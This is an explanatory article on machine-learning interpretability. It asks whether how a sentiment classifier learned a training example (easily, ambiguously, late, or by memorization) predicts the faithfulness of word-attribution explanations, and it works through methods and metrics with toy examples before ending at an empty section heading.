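# Does how an example was learned predict whether its explanation can be trusted?

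## The question and the terms it uses

A sentiment classifier is a program that classifies a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. Many are neural networks. Developers train them on thousands of reviews that people have labelled positive or negative, usually going through the whole collection several times. Each pass is called an epoch. A trained network does not give reasons for its answers, so developers often run a second procedure that highlights the words that seem to have mattered most.

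One such classifier learned three of its training reviews in different ways. It classed "A wonderful film, beautifully acted" as positive by the end of the first epoch and continued to do so. "Slow for an hour, then oddly moving" is also labeled positive, but the network's output for it switched between positive and negative and happened to be positive when training stopped. The third review, "Dreadful. Even Harcourt the butler looked bored," was labeled positive by mistake. The network classed it as negative for most of training, then switched to positive in the late epochs. It had memorized the label, since nothing in the other reviews supports it.

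The highlighting procedure might mark "wonderful" and "beautifully" in the first review, "moving" in the second, and "Harcourt" and "butler" in the third. Each display shows a few coloured words under the verdict "positive", so the three look alike. The question is whether the coloured words deserve equal trust in all three cases, or whether how the network learned each answer predicts how far a reader can rely on an explanation of it. A review that the network learned at once might be easy to explain because it has one obvious reason behind it, which any decent procedure will find. But if "wonderful" and "beautifully" might each have been enough alone, the procedure has to divide the credit between them somehow, which could make the explanation less reliable.

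### How a word gets its score

The highlighting is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's decision that a separate procedure produces after training. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) contrasts such explanations with models that people can read directly. In a decision tree of modest depth, the path from root to leaf gives the reasons for a prediction, but a large neural network has no such path.

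Feature attribution is a kind of post-hoc explanation that gives each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, an importance score. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) lists it among the most common kinds, alongside rules, concept-based explanations and counterfactuals (the nearest input that would have changed the answer). Methods that do this are also called saliency methods. Dozens exist, and four are enough to show where the scores come from.

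A toy classifier scores text using only three words. It adds 2.0 to the score if "great" occurs, subtracts 1.5 for "slow" and adds 0.3 for "film". Each word is coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so "a great, slow film" scores 2.0 − 1.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The model is linear because each word contributes a fixed amount, whatever the other words are.

Gradient times input scores a word by multiplying the number that stands for it by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes. For "great", the number is 1 and the gradient is 2.0, so the score is 2.0.

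*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information; for text this can be a vector of zeros. The method averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. The resulting scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. In the toy model the gradient is 2.0 everywhere on the line and the change is 1, so the score is again 2.0. Averaging makes a difference when the gradient changes along the line. The paper gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat stretch the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the only feature a score of 0, whereas integrated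 gradients gives it a score of 1.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. SHAP reveals the features to the model one at a time, measures how much the output changes when a given word is revealed, and averages that change over every possible order. In the toy model, adding "great" changes the output by 2.0 whichever words came before it.

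Deletion is the crudest of the four. It runs the model again without the word and subtracts the new score from the original. The toy review scores 0.8 with "great" and −1.2 without it, so the difference is 2.0.

So the methods agree, as they must for this kind of model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that gradient times input, integrated gradients, deletion and two further methods are equivalent on a linear model. They also trained a very shallow network on film reviews. It behaved almost linearly, with each word adding its share to the output regardless of context, and the methods agreed there too.

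SHAP agrees with the other methods only if it treats a word that the procedure has not yet revealed as absent. Lundberg and Lee instead use the word's average value over the data. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is then the weight times the difference between the word's value and its average value. If "great" has a weight of 2.0 and appears in one review out of ten, its score in a review that contains it is 2.0 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8, instead of 2.0.

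This agreement no longer holds when words interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a minimal example, a model whose output is the product of two features. In a review, these could be "not" and "bad", which count as praise only when both occur. The table compares this model with the linear one, using the absence of all words as the reference.

| Method | "great" (linear) | "slow" (linear) | "film" (linear) | "not" (product) | "bad" (product) |
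|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deletion | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

Deletion gives each word full credit because removing either one removes the praise. Integrated gradients and SHAP split the credit because their scores must sum to the output, which is 1. If the baseline already contains "not", integrated gradients gives all the credit to "bad". None of these scores is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the methods make different comparisons, and that the question of which one is correct is usually ill-posed.

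*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of disagreement. It argues that a single trained model can have only one true ranking of features for a given decision, so when methods disagree, at least one of them misdescribes the model. The product example counts against the strong form of this argument, because the whole computation is visible there and the split is still a matter of convention. The example does not rule out a weaker form, which is that a reader who sees only one coloured display cannot tell whether another standard method would have coloured it differently. Agreement, meaning the similarity of the scores that different methods give to the same input and model, at least measures that risk.

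### Faithful, plausible, correct

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two should be kept separate and that confusing them is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's actual reasoning. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

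The dreadful review shows how much the two can differ. "Harcourt" and "butler" look like absurd reasons for calling a review positive, but a display that highlights them is accurate if the network stored this one review under its rare words. A display that highlighted more sensible-looking words would then be false.

Whether a prediction is correct is a separate question from whether its explanation is faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation, while a convincing explanation may leave out what drove the output. The verdict on the dreadful review matches the recorded label but misreads the text, so it is correct in only one sense. Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness that never use the correct answer, because people need to understand a model's errors as much as its successes.

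They also warn against inferring that an explanation is faithful because it is useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to accept the answers shown with highlighted content words, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights reflect what the model did. This matters for any claim about easy and hard inputs, because a model is right more often on easy ones, and explanations that only look better on them would be mistaken for more trustworthy ones.

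People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

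### Easy, ambiguous, hard, memorized

Training dynamics are the record of how a model's output on one example changed during training. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) used these records to sort a language model's training examples into groups, and its names for the groups are still used.

An easy-to-learn example is one that the model predicts correctly and confidently through nearly all of training, as with the wonderful review. Most examples in the datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped were easy to learn. An ambiguous example is one for which the model's probability for the correct label varies widely from epoch to epoch, as with the slow-then-moving review. A hard-to-learn example is one that the model keeps getting wrong, often because the label is wrong. In one of their hard-to-learn examples, Jason is in a deep financial hole and the question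 is whether he or Joel managed a fortune poorly, but the recorded answer is Joel.

In all these descriptions, "correct" means that the prediction matches the recorded label, so a mislabeled example can be hard even for a good model. The groups also depend on the model, and another network trained on the same reviews may have a different set of easy examples.

Memorized examples can fall into more than one category of this scheme. A model gets a memorized example right only because that example was in its training data, and would get it wrong if retrained without it. Networks with many parameters can fit false labels, so a mislabelled review may be among the hard examples for most of a training run and be memorized by the end, as happened with the dreadful review. But a hard example that the network never fits is not memorized, and a correctly labelled example can be memorized because nothing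 else in the data resembles it.

### Checking on some inputs, relying on others

An overseer, such as an auditor, a regulator, or a doctor with a diagnostic program, cannot check every explanation. An auditor might examine a few hundred, find them sound, and then rely on the same method for thousands of decisions that no one will look at. If the checked inputs were mostly of the wonderful kind and the contested decisions are mostly of the slow-then-moving kind, the audit gives less reason to trust the explanations of those decisions than it appears to.

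Dasgupta and colleagues formalize this worry. Their measures of faithfulness depend on the mix of inputs that an explanation system receives in use, so a user may have to reassess the system in each new setting. They give the example of an animal recognizer whose explanations ignore marsupials, which might be reasonable in North America but not in Australia. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed that researchers grade faithfulness by region of the input space, down to single inputs, so that a method that is unreliable overall could still be used where it is known to work. They left open how to recognize those regions. Training history is one possible guide, and it is attractive because it requires little extra work, since the developer has to train the model anyway.

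Only training examples have a training record. A review that arrives after deployment has neither a training record nor a recorded label, so the overseer needs a stand-in.

One stand-in uses checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training. In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) run a new input through each saved copy. The input has no known label, so they compare each copy's prediction with the finished network's. An input counts as doubtful if the copies still disagree with the final prediction late in training. They designed the method to decide when a classifier should decline to answer, so using it to judge explanations would be an extension.

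Another stand-in is prediction depth, the earliest layer of the network from which comparing an example with its neighbours gives a settled prediction. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) computes it for both held-out and training examples. Some examples have a high depth when the network has not trained on them and a low depth when it has, which means that they look ambiguous until the network has seen their label. The stand-in and the training record would put such examples in different groups. No stand-in can mark a new input as memorized, because a network can only memorize inputs it was trained on.

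### The kinds of evidence

Very little research addresses the question directly. In the closest study, Jukić and colleagues grouped examples by their training dynamics and compared how well attribution methods agreed within each group. Their data include film reviews, so the experiment resembles the example above. However, they worked with two small networks and measured agreement, which is at best a proxy for faithfulness.

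Other work addresses the question indirectly. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) tracks word-importance scores across epochs to find when they settle, so it describes how the explanation itself changes during training. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) scores the reliability of an explanation for one input by comparing models that make equivalent predictions, without using training history. Studies of memorization provide cases where researchers know that a model is reproducing a particular training example, and experiments with planted shortcuts provide cases where they know what the model relied on. Language models also give explanations in their own words, which need different tests. Most of these studies hold fixed either how the model learned an example or how good the explanation is, so readers have to infer how the two are related.

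## How a training run is turned into a score for each example

To compare the three film reviews numerically, suppose the sentiment classifier trained for five epochs and the developer noted, after each epoch, the probability that the network gave to each review's recorded label. There is also a fourth review, "A triumph, if you enjoy watching paint dry." Its label, negative, is correct, but the network keeps classing it as positive. All the figures are invented.

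| Review | Recorded label | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "wonderful" | positive | .90 | .95 | .97 | .98 | .99 | .96 | .03 |
| B, "slow, then moving" | positive | .20 | .70 | .40 | .80 | .60 | .54 | .22 |
| C, "paint dry" | negative | .05 | .05 | .10 | .10 | .15 | .09 | .04 |
| D, "dreadful" | positive (a mistake) | .05 | .10 | .20 | .85 | .98 | .44 | .40 |

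### Dataset cartography: the mean and the spread

The last two columns are the coordinates that Swayamdipta and colleagues use to draw what they call a data map. If E is the number of epochs and p₁ to p_E are the probabilities of the recorded label, then

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability = √( [(p₁ − confidence)² + … + (p_E − confidence)²] / E )

For the slow-then-moving review, the five probabilities add up to 2.7, so confidence, their mean, is .54. Their squared distances from .54 add up to .232, and dividing by five and taking the square root gives a variability of .22. A third, coarser number, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the network was right, which with two labels means it gave the correct label a probability above one half.

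The map puts variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical one. The wonderful review is at the top left, among the easy-to-learn examples, and the paint-dry review is at the bottom left, among the hard-to-learn ones. The other two are to the right, in the ambiguous region. The dreadful review is the furthest right, even though its probability rose only once and stayed up. Standard deviation ignores the order of the readings, so a review whose probability went from .05 to .98, .10, .85 and then .20 would land on exactly the same spot.

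The regions have no fixed borders. To train a model only on ambiguous examples, Swayamdipta and colleagues selected the one-third of the dataset with the highest variability, so whether an example counts as ambiguous depends on the variability of the other examples.

"Dataset Cartography" also tested where wrong labels end up. The experiment flipped the labels of 1% of the training examples in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles, and retrained the model. All the flipped examples had previously been easy to learn. After retraining, they moved to lower confidence, and some also moved to higher variability. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped examples from clean ones without error on a test set, while one using only variability did much worse. In a sample of the original data relabelled by hand, 67% of the examples flagged by the confidence classifier were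 mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of those it did not flag.

### Forgetting events: the order of the readings

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count how many times the network forgets each example during training. A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies an example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so they check an example only when it is in the batch being trained on, which gives a lower bound on the true count. They call an example unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never forgets it. When ranking examples, they treat those the network never learns as forgotten infinitely many times.

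By these rules, the slow-then-moving review has one forgetting event, the drop from .70 to .40. The paint-dry review goes to the far end of the ranking. The dreadful review has no forgetting events, so it ties with the wonderful one.

Five readings are few, and in a real run the network would probably forget the dreadful review at some point. Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the network forgot every mislabelled image at least once. Still, the count alone does not identify an example that switches only once, late in training.

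Learning time is the first epoch from which the network is right about an example until the end of training. The network reaches this point at epoch 1 for the wonderful review, at epoch 4 for the dreadful one, and never for the paint-dry one. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) compared learning time with directly computed memorization scores for 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The correlation was moderate to high, and images learned later tended to be more memorized. This supports treating the dreadful review as memorized, but the slow-then-moving review also has a learning time of 4, because its last dip below one half came at epoch 3.

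### The memorization score: training with and without the example

No single training run can show what the network would have done without a given example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the score as a difference between two probabilities:

memorization = P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it)

The probabilities are calculated across networks whose training differs at random, for example in their starting weights. If 95 of 100 networks classify the dreadful review as positive when it is in their training data, and 4 of 100 do so when it is not, its score is .91. For the wonderful review, the counts might be 99 and 98, which gives a score of .01. The paint-dry review also scores about zero, because the networks get it wrong whether or not they trained on it.

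Removing one example at a time from a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each example is missing from roughly three networks in ten, so the same networks can be used to score every example. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. About 32% of the ImageNet examples scored .3 or more. Those scoring near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

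They also tried a faster version that trains the full network once and then retrains only its last layer on each subset. It found 38 CIFAR-100 examples with scores above .25, while the full procedure found 18,099. Most of the memorization had therefore happened in the layers before the last.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) argue that Feldman and Zhang's score measures something other than memorization. They give every training image a random second label and add an output layer trained to predict that label from the network's internal features. The extra layer does not affect the rest of the network. Because a random label has nothing to do with what the picture shows, the layer can succeed only if the features identify the individual picture. On CIFAR-100, this measure had a correlation of only .08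 with Feldman and Zhang's scores.

Becker and colleagues conclude that the older score really measures generalization, meaning whether the rest of the data is enough to classify the example. They give the example of two almost identical pictures, which keep each other's scores low even if the network has memorized both.

Part of this dispute is about what "memorization" means. A network may retain enough detail to pick out an easy picture without needing to have trained on that picture to classify it correctly. Feldman and Zhang's test is more useful for judging explanations because it measures whether the decision depended on that particular example. However, a low score does not prove that the network learned a general rule, since the training set may contain duplicates of the example.

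### Prediction depth: layers in place of epochs

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* computes each example's prediction depth from the trained network. At the input and after successive layers, it finds the 30 training examples whose activations are closest to those of the example being scored, and assigns their most common label to that layer. Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every assigned label, up to the output, matches the network's final prediction.

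Suppose a six-layer network's final prediction is "positive", and the guesses from layer 0 (the input) to layer 6 are negative, negative, positive, negative, positive, positive, positive. The last guess that differs from the final prediction is at layer 3, so the depth is 4. The "positive" at layer 2 does not count because the guess changed again afterwards.

Prediction depth uses only the network's final answer, while the other scores so far need the recorded label. It is still related to the training record. In four image datasets, examples that settled late in training also tended to settle in late layers.

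Comparing an example's depths with and without training on it gives a finer sorting than the data map:

| | Low depth when trained on | High depth when trained on |
|---|---|---|
| **Low depth when held out** | Easy | Looks like a different class |
| **High depth when held out** | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ambiguous |

Mislabelled pictures belong to the "looks like a different class" group. The network gives a clear and usually wrong answer for them until training fits it to the recorded label. The "ambiguous" group contains unclear photographs and rare kinds of object. The dreadful review would probably fall in the "looks like a different class" group, and the slow-then-moving review in the "ambiguous" group or among the examples that are ambiguous only until the label is known. Either way, the two reviews would be in different groups, although they share a region of the data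 map.

### Variance of gradients: a score made from explanations

*Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2020) scores each image using saliency maps made during training instead of after it. At each of several checkpoints, the method computes the gradient of the network's score for the class with respect to every pixel. It then takes the variance of each pixel's gradient across the checkpoints, averages these variances over all pixels, and expresses the result relative to other images of the same class.

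*Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) applies the method to text by taking gradients at the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. In a simplified case with one number per word and three checkpoints, a two-word review might have gradients of 2, 2, 2 for the first word and 0, 3, 0 for the second. The variances are 0 and 2, so the score before the comparison with the class is their average, 1.

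The ranking depends heavily on which checkpoints are used. When Agarwal and colleagues used only the first three epochs, images with high scores had lower error rates than images with low scores. With the last three, the order reversed. They suggest that easy examples drive the changes early in training and difficult ones later. They also trained on data with 20% of the labels shuffled and found that the average score of the shuffled examples differed from that of the rest (p < .001). Even with such a clear difference in averages, the score may still be unable to identify individual memorized examples.

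This score is awkward for studying explanations because it is computed from gradient explanations. A high value means that an example's gradient explanation kept changing during training, so a finding that high-scoring examples have unstable gradient explanations would partly follow from how the score is defined. Studies that sort examples by cartography or by the memorization score do not have this problem.

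### Hard, ambiguous and memorized are different things

Another score, cumulative sample loss, is common because it takes so little compute. It is the average of an example's loss over all epochs, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes it as a substitute for the memorization score. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability a classifier gives to the recorded label. The table adds cumulative sample loss to the other results for the four reviews. The last column is a guess at what retraining would show.

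| Review | Region of the data map | Forgetting events | Learned for good at epoch | Mean loss | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "wonderful" | easy to learn | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | near 0 |
| B, "slow, then moving" | ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 0.72 | unclear |
| C, "paint dry" | hard to learn | counted as infinite | never | 2.50 | near 0 |
| D, "dreadful" | ambiguous | 0 | 4 | 1.42 | high |

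Mean loss ranks the paint-dry review first, although its memorization score is near zero. Mean loss is a better substitute for the memorization score when a network trains until it fits almost every example, because a high mean loss can then only come from fitting an example late. A text classifier that trains for a few epochs may leave many examples unfitted, and these can have a high mean loss too.

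"Hard-to-learn" and "ambiguous" describe the course of one training run, while "memorized" describes what would change in another run. An ambiguous example may be memorized, like the dreadful review, or merely undecided, so any finding about explanations of ambiguous examples may cover both kinds.

The usual scores also don't show why an example is difficult. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, distinguish mislabelled, rare and complex examples, and show that learning time often doesn't separate them. They train a network on one half of the data until it fits every example, then continue training on the other half and record when it forgets each example from the first. It forgets mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly, and complex ones not at all.

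When 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were changed, this forgetting time identified the mislabelled images with a score of .94, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores from the first round alone ranged from .58 to .90. Maini and colleagues also tested it on film reviews with BERT, a language model they trained further to recognize sentiment. The sentences it forgot first were all mislabelled, including "Lacks depth", which was labelled positive.

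### Agreement between scores and between runs

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) found more agreement among scores in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*. They compared ten scores on CIFAR-10, including forgetting events, learning time, mean loss and variance of gradients. Most of the ten were averaged over 40 training runs. Even the least similar pair had a rank correlation above .6, and a single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation.

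This is consistent with the four reviews, because a correlation over 50,000 examples can be high even when many individual examples change rank. The main comparison also left out Feldman and Zhang's score and cartography's variability, and Kwok and colleagues say it is unclear how variability relates to the other proposed dimensions of difficulty.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared the variability of examples in CIFAR-100, leaving out the first five epochs, with the size of the network's error at epoch 10. The correlation across different runs was .64, or .88 after correction for random variation between runs. Late learning is a likely reason. If a network eventually fits nearly everything, the probability it gives to the label of an example that is still wrong at epoch 10 must later rise from low to high, as it did for the dreadful review, and that rise alone produces high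 variability. In such networks, examples classed as "ambiguous" may often be ones the network learned late.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey, cites a similar result for memorization. The number of epochs in which a network gets an example right correlates at .85 with how often networks get it right without having trained on it. Feldman and Zhang note that this second quantity is typically one minus their memorization score. A single run can therefore give a fair approximation of a score that otherwise takes thousands of runs to compute. Li, Luo and colleagues also criticize current research for lumping together valid but unusual examples and plain errors.

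Repeating a run with a new random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, shifts every score somewhat. Swayamdipta and colleagues report correlations of .75 or higher between seeds for both of their measures on WinoGrande, and Toneva and colleagues report an average correlation of .89 for forgetting events on CIFAR-10. Li and Ni estimate reliability, the share of the differences between examples that would reappear after retraining. It was .84 on CIFAR-100 and .79 on CIFAR-10 for variability, but only .58 and .55 for the early error score.

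These scores are good enough for comparing groups but less so for sorting individual examples. Kwok and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into an easier and a harder half, using scores averaged over five runs. When they repeated the split with five other runs, between 5% and 20% of the examples moved to the other half, depending on which score they used. Scores generally varied most for the difficult examples, which an overseer would most want to identify.

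Changing the architecture, the way a network's layers are built and connected, also changes the scores systematically. For most of their scores, Kwok and colleagues could perfectly distinguish two types of network using the values of eight sensitive examples. Prediction depths agreed better between two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, than between one of these and a plain layered network. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that similar models produced maps of similar overall shape, but a given example could lie in a different region. Feldman and Zhang's scores were fairly consistent across architectures of similar accuracy.

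Averaging over runs reduces the noise, but the score then no longer describes the single trained network that an explanation is about. If that network learned a review late, while most others would have learned it early, the average hides this. Cartography and forgetting counts can come from the same run that produced the network. Feldman and Zhang's score describes the training procedure as a whole, so it gives only a probability that the network in use memorized the example.

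*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that people who supply training data can manipulate memorization scores, which is a further concern if they have an incentive to do so.

### Language models that see most text about once

A large language model typically goes through most of its training text about once, so researchers can't average an example's measurements over several passes. Retraining the model thousands of times on different subsets of the text would cost far too much, so they have to rely on other records.

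The repetition count is the number of times a passage occurs in the training data. The model is more likely to be able to reproduce a passage word for word if the data contains hundreds of copies. Counting requires access to the data and a decision about how much two passages can differ and still count as copies. Near-duplicates also complicate Feldman and Zhang's score, though in a different way.

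Frequency is a looser measure of the same kind. It counts how often a word, name or fact occurs, in any wording, and is a rough guide to what the model had many chances to learn. Both measures depend only on the training data, so two models trained on the same text have identical counts even if only one of them memorized a passage.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, and developers often repeat it for several epochs, or passes through the data. Swayamdipta and colleagues made their data maps by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of text. A record of fine-tuning covers only the last part of the model's training. A film review may look easy to learn at this stage because its wording is plain, or because the model had already been trained on the same review.

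## How the reliability of one explanation is measured

Researchers test a display like the one for the wonderful review in four indirect ways. They check whether other methods colour the same words, whether the prediction changes when those words are removed, whether the colours stay the same after retraining, or whether the method can find a feature the researchers planted. A display can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

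### Agreement between methods

An agreement test correlates the scores from two or more attribution methods. Jukić and colleagues describe the reasoning that an explanation is more credible when several methods produce it. But the result depends heavily on the choice of correlation. They illustrate this with a toy example, a seven-word review scored by two methods.

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
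|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | .01 | .02 | .03 | .04 | .05 | .06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | .06 | .05 | .04 | .03 | .02 | .01 | .80 |

Both methods give "great" a high score and the other six words scores near zero. Kendall's rank correlation measures how often the two methods put a pair of words in the same order. Seven words make 21 pairs. The methods order the six pairs containing "great" the same way and the other 15 in opposite ways, so the correlation is (6 − 15) / 21 = −.43. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is .99.

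Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's correlation because the order of six words that hardly matter should not decide the result. But here "great" determines the correlation almost alone, and the other six scores could be in any order without bringing it below .99. An auditor could not use it to find out whether the network had also used "Japanese".

The gap is smaller on real data but still large. For film reviews and a small recurrent network, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (which scores words by how the network's response differs from its response to a reference input) had a Kendall correlation of .28 and a Pearson correlation of .60. DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant had correlations of 1 on both measures in all four datasets, probably because the two methods are closely related. Their agreement is little evidence that either is right, since methods that share an assumption can also share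 an error. With DistilBERT, a compact language model, the same pair had correlations of only .28 and .51 on film reviews.

### Removing the top-ranked words

*ERASER* (2019), a collection of text datasets in which people marked the words that support each label, introduced two measures based on removal. With p as the probability that the network gives to the class it predicted for the whole text,

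comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the top-ranked words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(top-ranked words alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose the network gives "positive" a probability of .99 for the wonderful review, .60 without "wonderful" and "beautifully", and .97 for those two words alone. Comprehensiveness is then .39 and sufficiency .02. If the display had coloured only "wonderful", removing that word might leave the probability at .97, because "beautifully" is still there. Comprehensiveness would then be .02, even though the network used the word.

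To avoid fixing the number of words in advance, researchers often remove the words one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, and average the drops. This average is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a text of N words,

AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i from 1 to N, of [p(whole text) − p(text without the top i words)]

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that a perfect explanation can get different scores in different models. It compares two linear models with four features, all present, and weights of .2, .3, .1 and .4 in one and 0, .1, .7 and .2 in the other. Both models output 1, and the weights are the correct attributions. Removing the features one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by a running total of .4, .7, .9 and 1.0, which gives an average of .75. The second model's output falls by .7, .9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average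 of .90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer features.

Interactions between features also change the limits on the score. In one example, the best possible score is .6 for a model where either feature of a pair is enough, and .925 where both are needed. By the same logic, the best possible score is lower for a review with two words of praise, either of which is enough for a positive prediction, than for one that depends on "not" and "bad" together. If easy examples tend to contain such redundant evidence, their explanations will get lower scores because of it.

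On short Yelp reviews, the ceiling was around .3 for one language model and .8 for another, so a score of .25 is close to the best possible in the first and poor in the second. The limits also varied between inputs to the same model. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits means trying every order in which the words can be removed, and a twelve-word text has 479 million possible orders. Their approximate search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They consider normalization unnecessary only for ranking attribution methods within a single model. By that standard, comparing easy and ambiguous inputs requires normalization, even if one model produced all the predictions.

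A text with words missing may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the output can change because the text is odd and not because the missing words mattered. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, give an example in which deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by either of two attribution methods lowered the prediction score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately wrong attribution for images, Fake-CAM, that outscored leading methods on existing measures.

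One remedy, called ROAR, is to remove the top-ranked features from the data and retrain the network, so that it has trained on inputs with gaps. Jukić and colleagues note that ROAR can miss important words, and that a recursive version which reduces this problem needs many retraining runs. ROAR also tests a different network from the one that made the decision. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from the start to restore hidden words, so texts with hidden words are normal inputs for it, but this doesn't help with a network already trained in the usual way.

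### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a case in which three criteria each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output. The model has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The criteria are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both applied to the two top-ranked features, and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change that the attribution predicts for each alteration of the input and the change that occurs.

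| Attribution scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first row gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero. But its two top-ranked features score only 1 out of 20 when they are the model's only input.

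Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not measurement errors. An explanation must be accurate to be faithful, but a set of coloured words has no definite meaning. It could mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that they would be enough to produce it. Numerical scores could also be predictions of how much the output would change without each word. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that they differ in which altered inputs they use, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Sarpong and Commey describe a further criterion, which is whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Methods designed to satisfy this property, such as integrated gradients, pass automatically.

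Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should guide the choice of method. American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on the same rule as SHAP splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The equal split is a defensible way to divide the joint effect, but it doesn't help an applicant looking for an error in the file.

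A finding that explanations are "more faithful" for one group of examples is therefore incomplete until it names the criterion.

### Stability across reruns and retrained models

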